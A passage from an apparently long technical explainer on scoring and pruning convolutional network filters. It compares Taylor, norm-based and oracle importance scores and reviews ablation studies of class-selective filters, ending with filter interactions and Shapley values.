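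Taking absolute values is essential because g is zero at a stationary point of training, so a signed average over the training images would be zero for every filter, whether or not the network needs it. Suppose gᵢ is −2 for each dog photograph and +2 for each of an equal number of cat photographs. Strengthening the filter would help with dogs and hurt with cats by the same amount, so the signed average is 0, but the average absolute value is 2. If the slopes follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. The score therefore measures how much the slope varies from image to image.

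Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, use squares instead:

squared Taylor(F) = average of g²

They multiply each feature map by a gate fixed at 1 and differentiate the loss with respect to it. This gate is the same as the gain α. In their main version, they average the slope over a small batch of images before squaring it, so slopes of opposite sign can partly cancel. This should not change the ranking much. If a filter's slopes on n independent images have mean zero and variance σ², the expected square of their average is σ²/n, so every filter's score shrinks by the same factor.

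Squaring also has a theoretical justification. The 2019 paper notes that the average of the squared slopes can be read as an entry of the Fisher information matrix, a standard statistical measure of how strongly a model's predictions depend on a parameter. For the usual classification loss, this entry equals the curvature h when the network's predicted probabilities match the true frequencies of the classes. The previous section showed that when the loss is at a minimum, removing a filter raises it by about ½h, so the score estimates a second-order effect using only first derivatives.

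The estimate can fail when a network fits its training images almost perfectly. The slopes are then close to zero on all of those images, so the score is close to zero too, even for a filter whose complete removal would greatly harm the network's performance.

### Four filters and three rankings

Suppose a layer has four filters, each producing one number per image, and an experimenter scores them on four images. The table gives invented values, with each filter's rank in brackets.

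| Filter | Outputs | Slopes of the loss | L1 norm | Share of zeros | Taylor score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, 5, 4 | 0.01, −0.01, 0, 0.01 | 9 (2nd) | 0% (1st) | 0.0325 (4th) |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 8 | 0, 0, 0, −0.25 | 6 (3rd) | 75% (4th) | 0.5 (1st) |
| C | 3, 2, 0, 0 | 0.2, −0.3, 0, 0 | 12 (1st) | 50% (3rd) | 0.3 (2nd) |
| D | 1, 1, 2, 0 | −0.1, 0.1, 0.05, 0 | 3 (4th) | 25% (2nd) | 0.075 (3rd) |

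Each score puts a different filter at the top. Filter A is always active, so it ranks first by share of zeros, but the loss hardly depends on it. Filter B responds to only one image, but removing it would raise the loss on that image by about 8 × 0.25 = 2. Filter C's products of output and slope are 0.6, −0.6, 0 and 0. Averaging them before taking the absolute value would cancel them out, giving a score of 0 and moving the filter from second place to last.

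### What is arbitrary about a norm

Multiplying filter D's weights and bias by 5 and dividing the next layer's weights for its map by 5 leaves the network's function unchanged, as the previous section showed. But it raises D's L1 norm from 3 to 15, which moves D from last place to first. D's share of zeros stays the same, because 5 times 0 is still 0. Its Taylor score also stays the same, because the outputs are 5 times as large and the slopes are a fifth as steep. Its class selectivity doesn't change either, because the factor cancels in the ratio.

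Weight decay removes some of this freedom. Let A be the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of a filter's incoming weights and bias, and B that of its outgoing weights. Rescaling by s makes their share of the penalty proportional to

s²A² + B²/s²

This is smallest when both terms equal AB. In a network without batch normalisation, trained to the end with weight decay, each filter's incoming and outgoing weights should therefore have equal norms, so the incoming norm also indicates the size of the outgoing weights.

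Batch normalisation cancels any change in the scale of a convolution's weights, with no adjustment needed in the next layer, so a small norm doesn't by itself show that a filter is unimportant. Liu and colleagues make a related point about scaling factors in networks without batch normalisation, where a factor could shrink while the convolution's weights grew to compensate, so its size would mean nothing. Yet the VGG-16 network that Li and colleagues pruned did have batch normalisation, and removing the filters with the smallest norms still worked better than removing random ones. Training evidently leaves some information about importance in the norms, although the function the network computes doesn't require it to.

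### Within a layer and across the network

Li and colleagues rank filters only against others in the same layer, which all have the same number of weights. The sums of absolute weights are not comparable across layers, because filters differ in size. A filter in VGG-16's first layer has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights, and one in its last convolutional layer has 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608. If the average absolute weight is 0.05 in both, the sums are 1.35 and 230.4, and a single threshold for the whole network would delete the entire first layer before removing any filter from the last.

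The 2016 Taylor score has a similar problem. Dividing by M has no effect on the ranking within a layer, but in VGG-16 M falls from 50,176 positions in the first layer to 196 in the last. To compare layers, Molchanov and colleagues divide each score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer:

normalised score = score / √(Σ score²)

Normalizing scores within each layer turns raw scores of 3 and 4 in one layer into 0.6 and 0.8, and does the same to raw scores of 0.03 and 0.04 in another. In the bird network, this raised agreement with the oracle ranking across all layers from 0.14 to 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. However, normalization treats every layer as equally important overall, and the 2019 paper reports that it fails in networks with skip connections.

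The oracle score needs no such correction, because a given rise in loss means the same in every layer. In a ranking of all 4,224 filters in the bird network by oracle score, median importance tended to fall with depth, and layers followed by pooling, which shrinks the maps, tended to matter more. Every layer still had some filters that ranked high in the whole network. The squared Taylor score estimates a change in loss, so Molchanov and colleagues could use it across layers without normalising it. Liu and colleagues also apply one threshold to the batch normalisation scales of the whole network, although *OrthoReg* (Lubana, Trivedi and colleagues, 2020) lists this scale among the scores originally meant for use within a layer.

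### How well cheap scores predict the oracle

The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. For N filters, with dᵢ the difference between filter i's ranks on two lists,

S = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (N(N² − 1))

A rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Among the four invented filters, the correlation is exactly 0 between the L1 norm and the Taylor score, and −1 between the share of zeros and the Taylor score.

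In the 2016 paper, Molchanov and colleagues compared several scores with the absolute oracle score. The table gives the correlations within layers for the bird network and for AlexNet, an earlier classifier trained on ImageNet.

| Score | VGG-16, birds | AlexNet, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| First-order Taylor | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Optimal Brain Damage | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Standard deviation of outputs | 0.57 | 0.19 |
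| Mean output | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Share of zeros | 0.35 | −0.06 |
| Size of weights | 0.27 | 0.57 |

The Taylor score did much better than the other scores in the bird network, where its correlation ranged from 0.95 in the first layer to 0.54 in the eighth. In AlexNet it did no better than Optimal Brain Damage, which uses the curvature of the loss, and barely better than the size of the weights, which requires no data. The scores based on outputs were almost useless in AlexNet. The often-quoted figure of 0.73 therefore describes one network fine-tuned on one small dataset.

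The squared score did better. The 2019 paper tested it on three networks trained on ImageNet. The next table gives the correlations within layers and across the whole network.

| Score | ResNet-101 | VGG-11 | DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Taylor | 0.870 / 0.965 | 0.974 / 0.999 | 0.849 / 0.932 |
| Size of weights | 0.651 / 0.587 | 0.603 / 0.812 | 0.737 / 0.300 |
| Batch normalisation scale | 0.405 / 0.807 | 0.438 / 0.257 | 0.471 / 0.597 |
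| 2016 Taylor score | 0.586 / 0.287 | 0.581 / 0.968 | 0.699 / 0.472 |

Within layers, weight size predicted the oracle better than the batch normalisation scale did in all three networks. Across the whole network, the scale predicted it better than weight size did in ResNet-101 and DenseNet-201, but much worse in VGG-11. All three networks were trained without the penalty that Liu and colleagues use to make the scale informative.

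How well the squared score agrees with the oracle depends on where the gate is placed. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, their correlation for the first convolution in each block was 0.955 with the gate after batch normalisation and 0.275 with the gate before it. This is probably because batch normalisation in training mode cancels a gain applied before it, so the derivative with respect to that gain is almost zero for every filter and the ranking is mostly noise.

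Prakash, Storer and colleagues (2018), in *RePr*, report a less favourable result for the Taylor score. The correlation was close to 0.73 early in training but fell sharply as their networks converged. They attribute this to the slopes, which become small for filters that have already learned something useful. Not every trained network shows this weakness, since the 2019 correlations come from networks that had finished training. The two tests also differed. Prakash and colleagues used the earlier version of the score and worked with small networks, in one case three layers of 32 filters. Their oracle was the fall in accuracy on held-out images, whereas the 2016 paper used the change in training loss.

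Their own score measures how much a filter overlaps with others in its layer. They write each filter's weights as one long list, scale it to length 1, and take the dot product of every pair of lists. The score of a filter is

overlap(F) = (1/J) Σ |F · F′|

summed over the other filters F′ in the layer, which has J filters in all. If a filter in a layer of four has dot products of 0.9, 0.1 and −0.2 with the others, its overlap is 1.2/4 = 0.3. The filters with the most overlap count as the least important, because the others can presumably stand in for them.

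This orthogonality score correlated with the oracle at 0.38 by value and 0.58 by rank, which is respectable for a method that needs no images. The other scores did very poorly by rank. Because each list is scaled to length 1, rescaling a filter does not change its own overlap. Rescaling a filter in the previous layer can change the overlap, because it enlarges or shrinks one slice of every filter in this layer and so alters the angles between them.

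All these correlations concern damage before retraining. *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024) found no detectable correlation between accuracy after retraining and either the magnitude or the Taylor score of what was pruned.

### Scores that rank filters alike

Agreement between two scores is weak evidence for either if both measure nearly the same thing. *Rethinking the Pruning Criteria for Convolutional Neural Network* (Huang, Shao and colleagues, 2020) compared four scores based on weights: the L1 norm, the L2 norm, the distance from the layer's geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all its filters), and the sum of a filter's distances to the others. The Spearman correlations between them exceeded 0.9 in most layers. In the third convolutional layer of VGG-16, the same eight filters ranked as the least important on all four scores, in slightly different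 orders. Agreement was lower in layers where the filter size changes.

A statistical model can explain why a filter's L1 norm, its L2 norm and its distance from the geometric median of the layer's filters give similar rankings. The model treats the weights of a layer's filters as approximately independent draws from one normal distribution centred on zero. The geometric median then lies close to zero, so a filter's distance from it is nearly the same as its L2 norm. When each filter has thousands of weights, the L1 and L2 norms also rise and fall together.

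The same model implies that the norms hardly differ from one filter to the next. For a filter with d weights of standard deviation σ, the L2 norm has a mean of about σ√d and a standard deviation of about σ/√2, so its relative spread is

1/√(2d)

For a filter with 4,608 weights, the standard deviation of the L2 norm is about 1 per cent of its mean. Huang and colleagues conclude that the L1 norm separates filters better than the L2 norm, but they divide the variance of each norm by its mean, and this ratio changes if all the weights are multiplied by a constant. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean avoids that problem and gives about 1.1 per cent for the L1 norm, so neither norm has much of an advantage under their model.

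Real filters vary more than this. *Filter Pruning via Geometric Median for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Acceleration* (2018) reports that most norms in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 lie between 0.8 and 1.0. Even so, the smallest norm is about 0.8, four fifths of the largest, so that filter is not an obvious candidate for removal. Li and colleagues had seen the practical effect in VGG-16, where layers whose filters had similar norms were more sensitive to pruning than layers whose norms fell steeply.

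### Scores that change as filters go

Removing filters can make an importance ranking out of date. Ding and colleagues pruned the 64 filters of AlexNet's first layer one by one, without retraining. Accuracy was clearly higher when they recomputed the oracle scores after each removal than when they kept the original scores. If two filters carry the same information, each looks dispensable while the other is present, and removing one makes the other important. Scoring on 100,000 images instead of 10,000 improved accuracy only marginally, so the original scores did worse because they were out of date, not because the sample was too small.

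Adding up individual scores to predict the damage from removing a group runs into the same difficulty. The squared Taylor estimate for two filters with slopes g₁ and g₂ is

(g₁ + g₂)² = g₁² + g₂² + 2g₁g₂

Adding two filters' separate scores leaves out the last term, which is twice the product of their slopes. The scores add up to 2 whether the slopes are 1 and 1 or 1 and −1, but the group estimate is 4 in the first case and 0 in the second. Lubana and colleagues tested this in VGG-13 on CIFAR-100 by removing random groups of 10 to 40 per cent of the filters. As the groups grew, the correlation between the summed scores and the squared change in loss fell to nearly zero. The correlation stayed high in a network they had retrained with a penalty on overlap between filters.

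Ding and colleagues' approximated oracle keeps the ablation but makes it cheaper. Instead of running the network to its final loss, they measure how far an ablation changes the output of the next layer:

damage = ‖output − output without F‖² / ‖output‖²

One method scores the filters in all layers at the same time. For each batch of images, it silences a random half of the candidate filters in a layer and assigns the resulting damage to every filter in that half. After many batches, each filter's score is its average damage over many different combinations. The half with the lowest scores becomes the new set of candidates, and the halving continues until every remaining filter falls below a damage threshold or only one is left. Neuron Shapley uses Shapley values, which average a filter's effect over all possible combinations of the other filters.

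If silencing a filter leaves the next layer's output unchanged, it cannot affect anything that depends on that output alone. A large change in that output, however, may still have little effect on later layers. In the AlexNet comparison, the approximated oracle was almost as good as the full one, but Ding and colleagues used the final loss there because they were pruning only one layer. The result therefore supports scoring filters in random halves, but it does not test the next-layer measure against the oracle.

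## What removing a single filter does to accuracy

Removing one filter from a trained image classifier usually changes its overall accuracy by a fraction of a percentage point. In 2018 two groups ran this experiment and drew very different conclusions about class-selective filters, which respond mostly to images of one class. Morcos and colleagues found that selective filters were no more important than the rest, and in one network less important. Zhou and colleagues found that removing a single selective filter could lower accuracy on one class by 50 percentage points. Both sets of measurements can be right, because the first group averaged performance over all classes, while the second also looked at each class separately. Researchers still disagree about how much selective filters explain about a network.

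### Selectivity and average performance

Morcos and colleagues studied a small fully connected network that classified handwritten MNIST digits and two convolutional networks, a plain 11-layer one for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer residual one for ImageNet. In the convolutional networks, they set one feature map at a time to zero, measured how much the loss on test images rose, and compared this rise with the filter's class selectivity.

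In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the effect of removing it on accuracy was 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units had almost no effect. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective filters tended to harm accuracy less. In the ImageNet network, removing selective filters did no more harm than removing unselective ones.

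The figure of −0.428 is hard to interpret because it pools filters from every layer. In these networks, filters in deeper layers tended to be more selective, and removing them tended to do less harm. Suppose every filter in an early layer has a selectivity near 0.1 and raises the loss by about 0.05 when removed, while every filter in a late layer has a selectivity near 0.6 and raises the loss by about 0.005. Selectivity is then unrelated to the harm within either layer, but the pooled correlation is strongly negative. Morcos and colleagues checked for this by calculating the correlation separately for each layer. The early layers showed a negative relationship and accounted for most of the overall result, while the later layers showed no relationship.

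The selectivity index could also have been the wrong measure, because it gives a low score to a filter that carries a little information about every class. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with mutual information, which measures how much a filter's output reduces uncertainty about the class, whichever classes it helps to separate. Mutual information was also generally a poor predictor of a filter's importance, although the two were somewhat related in the first and last layers of the CIFAR-10 network.

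They concluded that highly selective filters might even be harmful, and that methods for understanding a network through its most selective units "may be misleading". They cautioned that they had measured selectivity only for classes, and that the result might not hold for features such as edges or textures.

### Why networks that memorise are more fragile

Morcos and colleagues found the selectivity result while studying why some networks do well on new images and others only fit their training set. They trained networks on data with some or all of the labels shuffled. No pattern links a shuffled label to its image, so the network can only memorise it. They expected memorising to use more of the network's capacity, so that removing a random filter would be more likely to remove something the network needed.

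To test this, they removed more and more filters in random order and plotted the remaining accuracy. They used training accuracy, since a network trained on shuffled labels has nothing to generalise. All the curves started near 100 per cent and ended at chance. The networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much sooner, though the curves did not always follow the exact order of the proportion of wrong labels. In the two convolutional networks, they removed filters only from the last three layers.

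The same link appeared without shuffling. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of identical design on CIFAR-10, varying only the initial weights, the order of the images and the learning rate. The five that did best on new images withstood removals better than the five that did worst. In a further set of 192 networks, covering 96 combinations of training settings, the area under the removal curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. An experimenter could therefore use this area to pick good settings without a test set. When Morcos and colleagues did this with random groups of 48 combinations, they picked one of the best five 83 per cent of the time.

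Dropout, which switches off random units during training, gave only limited protection against this kind of damage. Digit networks trained with dropout fractions of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 lost little accuracy until the share of removed units passed the fraction used in training. Beyond that point, accuracy fell much faster in networks that had memorised shuffled labels than in those trained on true labels.

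Morcos and colleagues suggest that a memorising network can withstand the loss of units by storing the same information in several of them, but training encourages only as many copies as the dropout fraction requires. If there are three copies and a random fraction p of the units is removed, the probability of losing all three is about p³, which is under 3 per cent when p is 0.3 and 34 per cent when p is 0.7.

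Batch normalisation had a clearer effect. CIFAR-10 networks trained with it were consistently more robust to removals than networks trained without it. Their filters were also less selective on average, yet carried more mutual information about the classes. The link between robustness and lower selectivity is part of why Morcos and colleagues doubted that selectivity was useful, but it is only a correlation, since batch normalisation changes much else about training.

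### Looking at one class at a time

Zhou and colleagues repeated the single-filter experiment with AlexNet and ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, training each on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Each time they removed a filter, they recorded how much accuracy dropped overall and for each class. They summarised the class results by the largest drop in any one class.

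The main example is a filter that responds most strongly to beds, in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6 per cent to 50.4, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing another filter, which responded to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points, and accuracy on fountains and hot springs also fell. In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a filter that responded to trade signs on a white background reduced accuracy most on ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. In each case, the affected classes are ones whose images tend to contain the pattern the filter responds to.

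In the Places network, removing a single filter from any of the three convolutional layers tested never lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. But for more than half of the filters in the last convolutional layer, removing the filter lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

The worst of 365 classes will look bad by chance even if the removed filter has no special role. Suppose removing such a filter changes whether the network is right on 5 per cent of the images, with gains and losses equally likely. Places has 200 validation images per class, so the drop in one class has a standard deviation of √(0.05/200), or about 1.6 points. The largest of 365 such drops would typically be around three standard deviations, or 5 points. Drops of 15, 23 and 50 points are far larger than that. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and only 50 validation images in each, so the same calculation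 gives a largest drop of about 10 points by chance, and a drop of that size would be weak evidence of a special role.

### How a large loss disappears in the average

Every class in Places has the same number of validation images, so the overall drop is the plain average of the class drops:

overall drop = (1/365) Σ class drops

If accuracy falls by 50 points in one of the 365 classes and stays the same in the rest, overall accuracy falls by 50/365, or 0.14 points. Removing the bed filter lowers accuracy by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms, so the network gets 46 more youth hostels and 30 more bedrooms wrong, out of 73,000 validation images. Together, these two losses lower overall accuracy by (23 + 15)/365, or 0.10 points, about half of the reported drop of 0.2. For overall accuracy to fall by a full point, the losses across classes would have to total 365 points, for example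 50 points in each of seven classes and 15 in an eighth.

The same arithmetic explains how selective filters can look unimportant by one measure and important by the other. An unselective filter whose removal lowers every class's accuracy by 0.5 points also lowers overall accuracy by 0.5 points. That is more than three times the overall drop from removing the filter that lowers one class's accuracy by 50 points, although no class would noticeably suffer. The unselective filter therefore ranks higher by overall accuracy, while the selective filter ranks higher by largest class drop, which is 100 times as large.

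This explanation fits the CIFAR-10 result less well. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so losing 50 points of accuracy on one of them would lower overall accuracy by 5 points, which would be easy to detect. If selective filters in that network had been as important to their classes as the waterfall filter was to waterfalls, Morcos and colleagues should have seen large effects. The selective filters in the network's early layers probably did matter less, perhaps because other filters carried the same information.

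### What predicts the damage

Zhou and colleagues also asked which properties of a filter predict the two kinds of drop. Besides selectivity and the L1 norm of the weights, they measured how strongly a filter's output correlates with the probability the network gives to a class, and how closely its active regions match labelled concepts such as "bed" or "wheel".

The signs of their correlations are easy to misread. They report that a filter's selectivity correlates positively with the overall accuracy drop and negatively with the largest class drop. They explain this as meaning that removing a more selective filter does less damage overall but more damage to one class. That explanation fits the signs only if a drop counts as a negative number, so that a bigger loss is a lower value. Read that way, the overall result agrees with Morcos and colleagues, who had not measured the largest class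 drop.

The L1 norm behaved differently from the other properties. Removing filters with larger weights did more damage, both to overall accuracy and to accuracy on the worst-affected class. Zhou and colleagues suggest this may be why engineers have successfully used the norm to guide pruning. The finding also fits a side result from Morcos and colleagues, who found no correlation between selectivity and the L1 norm in their ImageNet network and a negative one in their CIFAR-10 network.

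Size and importance are much more weakly linked for individual weights than for filters. In *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared the largest tenth of a network's weights with the tenth whose removal changed accuracy most. The two groups overlapped by at most about 25 per cent, compared with the 10 per cent expected if the rankings were unrelated. This doesn't contradict the result for filters, because a filter's norm combines many weights, and because removing one weight barely affects accuracy, so the ranking by accuracy change is probably very noisy.

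In a stricter test, Zhou and colleagues tried to predict which class a filter's removal would hurt most. They trained five copies of the Places network from different starting weights, fitted a simple classifier to the filters in the last convolutional layer of three copies, and tested it on the other two. The classifier predicted the right class out of 365 for 38.67 per cent of filters using their match with labelled concepts, 38.28 per cent using the correlation measure and 38.08 per cent using selectivity. Random guessing would be right about 0.3 per cent of the time. The three measures did equally well for practical purposes, although Zhou and colleagues rank the concept measure first. The two test networks have only 512 such filters between them, and the classifier was right for 198 using the concept measure and 195 using selectivity. More importantly, a relationship learned on some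 networks also held in others, which chance patterns in the validation images of one network could not explain.

### Removing the filters that matter most to one class

A class usually keeps some of its accuracy after losing its most important filter. To see how many filters each class depends on, Zhou and colleagues ran a separate greedy search for each class in the last convolutional layer of the Places network. Each step removes the filter whose loss lowers the class's accuracy most, with all previously removed filters still missing.

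After 5 removals the class had lost about 28 percentage points of accuracy on average, and after 10 it had lost more than 40, from a starting average of only about 50 per cent. So 10 of that layer's 256 filters, or 4 per cent, supported most of a typical class's accuracy. Removing a random sequence of filters made a negligible difference. The comparison somewhat favours the greedy search, because it selects filters by the same accuracy loss that measures their effect. But a search that only exploited noise would be unlikely to produce drops this large.

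*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a network that classifies sound. Silencing 22 neurons that responded to both angry and happy speech lowered accuracy on those two classes but barely changed it on the others. Silencing random neurons had smaller, scattered effects.

### Filters compared with random directions

Perhaps any small piece of a layer's output would matter to some class, whether or not it corresponds to a filter. Zhou and colleagues tested this possibility by removing random directions. At each position in the image, the outputs of a layer's 256 filters form a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point *a* in a 256-dimensional space. Silencing one filter sets one coordinate to zero. To remove a random direction, they rotated the space at random, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated back. For a direction *u* of length 1, the result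 is

a′ = a − (a · u)u

If no coordinate is set to zero, rotating and rotating back changes nothing, so the rotation itself does no damage.

The comparison is fair in one important respect, because an average random direction carries as much of the layer's activity as an average filter. For any complete set of perpendicular directions, whether the filters or their rotated versions, the squares of the removed parts add up to the squared length of *a*. However, removing a random direction takes a little from every filter.

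In both AlexNet and ResNet-18, removing a filter reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did. Filters also mattered slightly more to overall accuracy, but the gap was so small that Zhou and colleagues magnified the scale 1,000 times to show it. This suggests that the network concentrates information about particular classes in individual filters more than chance would explain, and that the class-specific damage doesn't come merely from losing one of 256 dimensions.

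Training methods can weaken this concentration. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation to all five convolutional layers of AlexNet, overall accuracy stayed about the same and the worst-class drops became smaller, consistent with the lower selectivity that Morcos and colleagues had found. Dropping half the filters of the last convolutional layer at each training step had a stronger effect. It greatly reduced the worst-class drops for that layer and the number of filters with a recognisable meaning, but lowered accuracy by 2 points. The worst-class drops in the layer before it became larger, as if some of the specialisation had moved there. A network's dependence on single filters is therefore partly a result of how it is trained, and the bed filter's importance in a plain AlexNet is weak evidence of how a network with batch normalisation recognises youth hostels.

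### Training networks to be less selective

Two years later, Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos, the lead author of the first study, argued in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (2020) that removing filters could not settle the matter, for two reasons. First, when experimenters remove filters one at a time, redundancy can make a property the network needs look unimportant. Second, removal damages a network that has already learned to rely on the missing filter, so it cannot show whether the network had to learn selective filters.

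They therefore changed the training instead. The selectivity index is differentiable, so they could add it to the loss:

loss = classification loss − η × (mean selectivity)

The mean is taken over the filters in each layer, then over all layers except the output layer. A negative η penalises selectivity and a positive η rewards it. Twenty networks were trained for each setting.

In ResNet-18, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, an η of −1 cut mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57 per cent to 53.60 per cent. At −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was no different from the ordinary network's. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy. The other two networks, both trained on CIFAR-10, did not improve but lost little accuracy. A 20-layer residual network kept its accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and lost about 2 points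 when it fell by a factor of 20. A version of VGG-16 lost about half a point when selectivity was cut to a fifth, and about 1 point when it was cut to a tenth.

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the smallest strength tested. At an η of 5, ResNet-18's accuracy fell to about 25 per cent. Some of the loss in the 20-layer network could have come from filters that had stopped responding to any input, a known problem with ReLUs. Leavitt and Morcos replaced the ReLU with a version that lets some negative signal through, which revived every dead filter but recovered little of the accuracy.

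A network might also satisfy the penalty by mixing its selective filters together. Suppose one filter outputs 4 for dogs and 0 for cats, and another outputs 0 for dogs and 4 for cats, so both have a selectivity of 1. The network could replace them with two mixtures, one equal to three times the first filter plus the second, and the other equal to the first plus three times the second. The mixtures output 12 and 4 for dogs, and 4 and 12 for cats, so each has a selectivity of only 0.5. But the next layer can recover the original filters exactly by subtracting one mixture from the other in the right proportions.

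To check whether the networks had simply mixed their filters, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the combinations of filters with the highest possible selectivity. In all but the last two convolutional layers, these combinations became less selective as the penalty grew, which ruled out simple mixing there. In the last two, they stayed about as selective whatever the penalty. Single filters near the output evidently don't need to be selective for the layers as a whole to separate the classes.

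The penalty's effect varied with depth in a similar way when it was applied to only part of the network. Applying it to the first three layers helped ResNet-18 and had little effect on the 20-layer network. Applying it to the last three improved ResNet-18 by less than half a point at best and made the 20-layer network worse.

These experiments show that a network can reach normal accuracy, and occasionally better, with filters that are far less selective than those it would learn by itself. They do not show that an ordinary network makes no use of its selective filters. An AlexNet trained in the usual way may need its bed filter to recognise youth hostels, while a network trained under the penalty may recognise them from a combination of twenty filters, none of which responds mainly to beds. Zhou and colleagues' finding is compatible with Leavitt and Morcos's, because the first concerns what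 a particular trained network depends on and the second concerns what the task requires.

Leavitt and Morcos offer a different explanation of the class results, in which accuracy gains in other classes can offset the damage to one class and leave overall accuracy unchanged. Zhou and colleagues did see small gains in a few classes that had no obvious connection with the filter. But such gains aren't needed to explain the bed filter's results. The losses on youth hostels and bedrooms lower overall accuracy by only 0.10 points, less than the 0.2 points the network actually lost, so averaging over 365 classes is enough to hide them.

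Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe an experiment that would distinguish between the two views. If single filters represent the features a network needs, removing a filter selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to the filter's selectivity. If combinations of filters represent them, removing the combination that best represents curves should lower accuracy more than removing any one filter. Zhou and colleagues' results fit the first prediction reasonably well, though they concern selectivity for classes rather than features. Their control doesn't test the second prediction, because it compared filters with random directions rather than with the directions most selective for a class.

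### Selective filters early in training

If a network can do without selective filters, why does ordinary training produce them? To investigate, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, trained ten copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet and measured selectivity after each epoch, or pass through the data (*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, 2023). Selectivity rose steeply in the first epoch in all four of the network's main stages. Over the next few epochs it fell and levelled off in the first three stages, but stayed high in the last, at about 0.7.

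They also removed filters at different points in training, either starting with the most selective or in random order. In the first three stages, removing selective filters did more harm in the early epochs than later, although the pattern was weak in the second stage. Even in the early epochs, removing filters at random did more harm than removing the selective ones.

Ranadive and colleagues provide the stronger evidence by applying the selectivity penalty to the first three stages at an η of −20. Networks trained with the penalty from the start performed clearly worse than ordinary ones, while those that began it after one epoch or later performed about as well. They conclude that selective filters are necessary for successful training during a short early period and remain afterwards as a leftover. They speculate that the network behaves almost linearly at first, so all its layers learn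 the same crude way of separating the classes.

"Necessary" seems too strong a word for this result. At an η of −1, the penalty made little difference even from the start. When Ranadive and colleagues applied the full penalty for only the first four epochs, the network caught up by epoch 20, so suppressing early selectivity delayed learning but didn't prevent it. The full penalty may also interfere with early training in other ways, since it competes with the classification loss before the network has learned anything.

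In the fully trained networks, the effect of removing selective filters depended on depth. In the first three stages, removing filters at random did more damage than removing the most selective ones first, as Morcos and colleagues' early-layer results would suggest. In the last stage, removing the most selective filters first did more damage to overall accuracy. Morcos and colleagues had found no relationship in late layers, but they removed feature maps one at a time, whereas Ranadive and colleagues removed them cumulatively. If several late filters respond to the same class, removing one may have little effect, while removing all of them may cause the network to fail on that class.

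## Removing several filters at once

Removing two filters together can do far more harm than removing each one separately would suggest. Suppose a network answers "dog" when the dog score is higher than the cat score. For one photograph of a dog, the cat score is 2, and two identical filters, A and B, each add 3 to the dog score. Ablating either filter leaves a dog score of 3, so the network still gives the right answer. Ablating both leaves 0, and the network answers "cat". An experimenter who ablated one filter at a time would see the right answer both times and conclude that the network needs neither filter.

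The reverse happens if the cat score is 4. Removing either filter makes the answer wrong, and removing the other as well does no further harm.

| Filters left intact | Dog score | Correct if the cat score is 2 | Correct if the cat score is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | yes | yes |
| Only one of them | 3 | yes | no |
| Neither | 0 | no | no |

The size of the discrepancy is the interaction between the two filters:

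interaction = drop(A and B) − drop(A) − drop(B)

Counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 when the cat score is 2, and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 when it is 4. The effects of removing each filter separately add up to the effect of removing both only if the interaction is 0. Since the filters are the same in both cases, whether one can stand in for the other depends partly on the image.

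The effects of removing individual filters also fail to add up when the loss changes smoothly. If the next layer gives two identical maps the same weights, the loss depends only on the sum of their gains. Let h be the curvature of the loss with respect to this sum at a minimum. Removing one filter lowers the sum by 1 and raises the loss by about ½h. Removing both lowers the sum by 2 and raises the loss by about ½ · 2² · h = 2h, which is twice the total of the two separate effects. For n identical filters, the separate effects underestimate the joint effect by a factor of n.

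Meyes and colleagues found such interactions in a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, with 20 units in its first hidden layer. Removing some pairs of units together did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each unit alone. For example, the network correctly classified more than half of the sixes when either unit 12 or unit 19 was removed, but not when both were.

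### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides credit among contributions that depend on each other. The calculation starts with every filter ablated and restores them one at a time. A filter's Shapley value is the accuracy gained when it is restored, averaged over all possible orders.

Two filters have only two orders. With a cat score of 2, whichever filter comes back first makes the answer correct and the other adds nothing. Filter A therefore gets 1 in one order and 0 in the other, for a Shapley value of ½, and so does B. The general formula gives the same result:

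φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(S with i) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

Here n is the number of filters, S runs over every set of filters that leaves out filter i, V is the accuracy with only those filters intact, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets that are the same size as S. For filter A, the empty set contributes (1 − 0)/1 = 1 and the set containing only B contributes (1 − 1)/1 = 0, so its value is ½(1 + 0) = ½.

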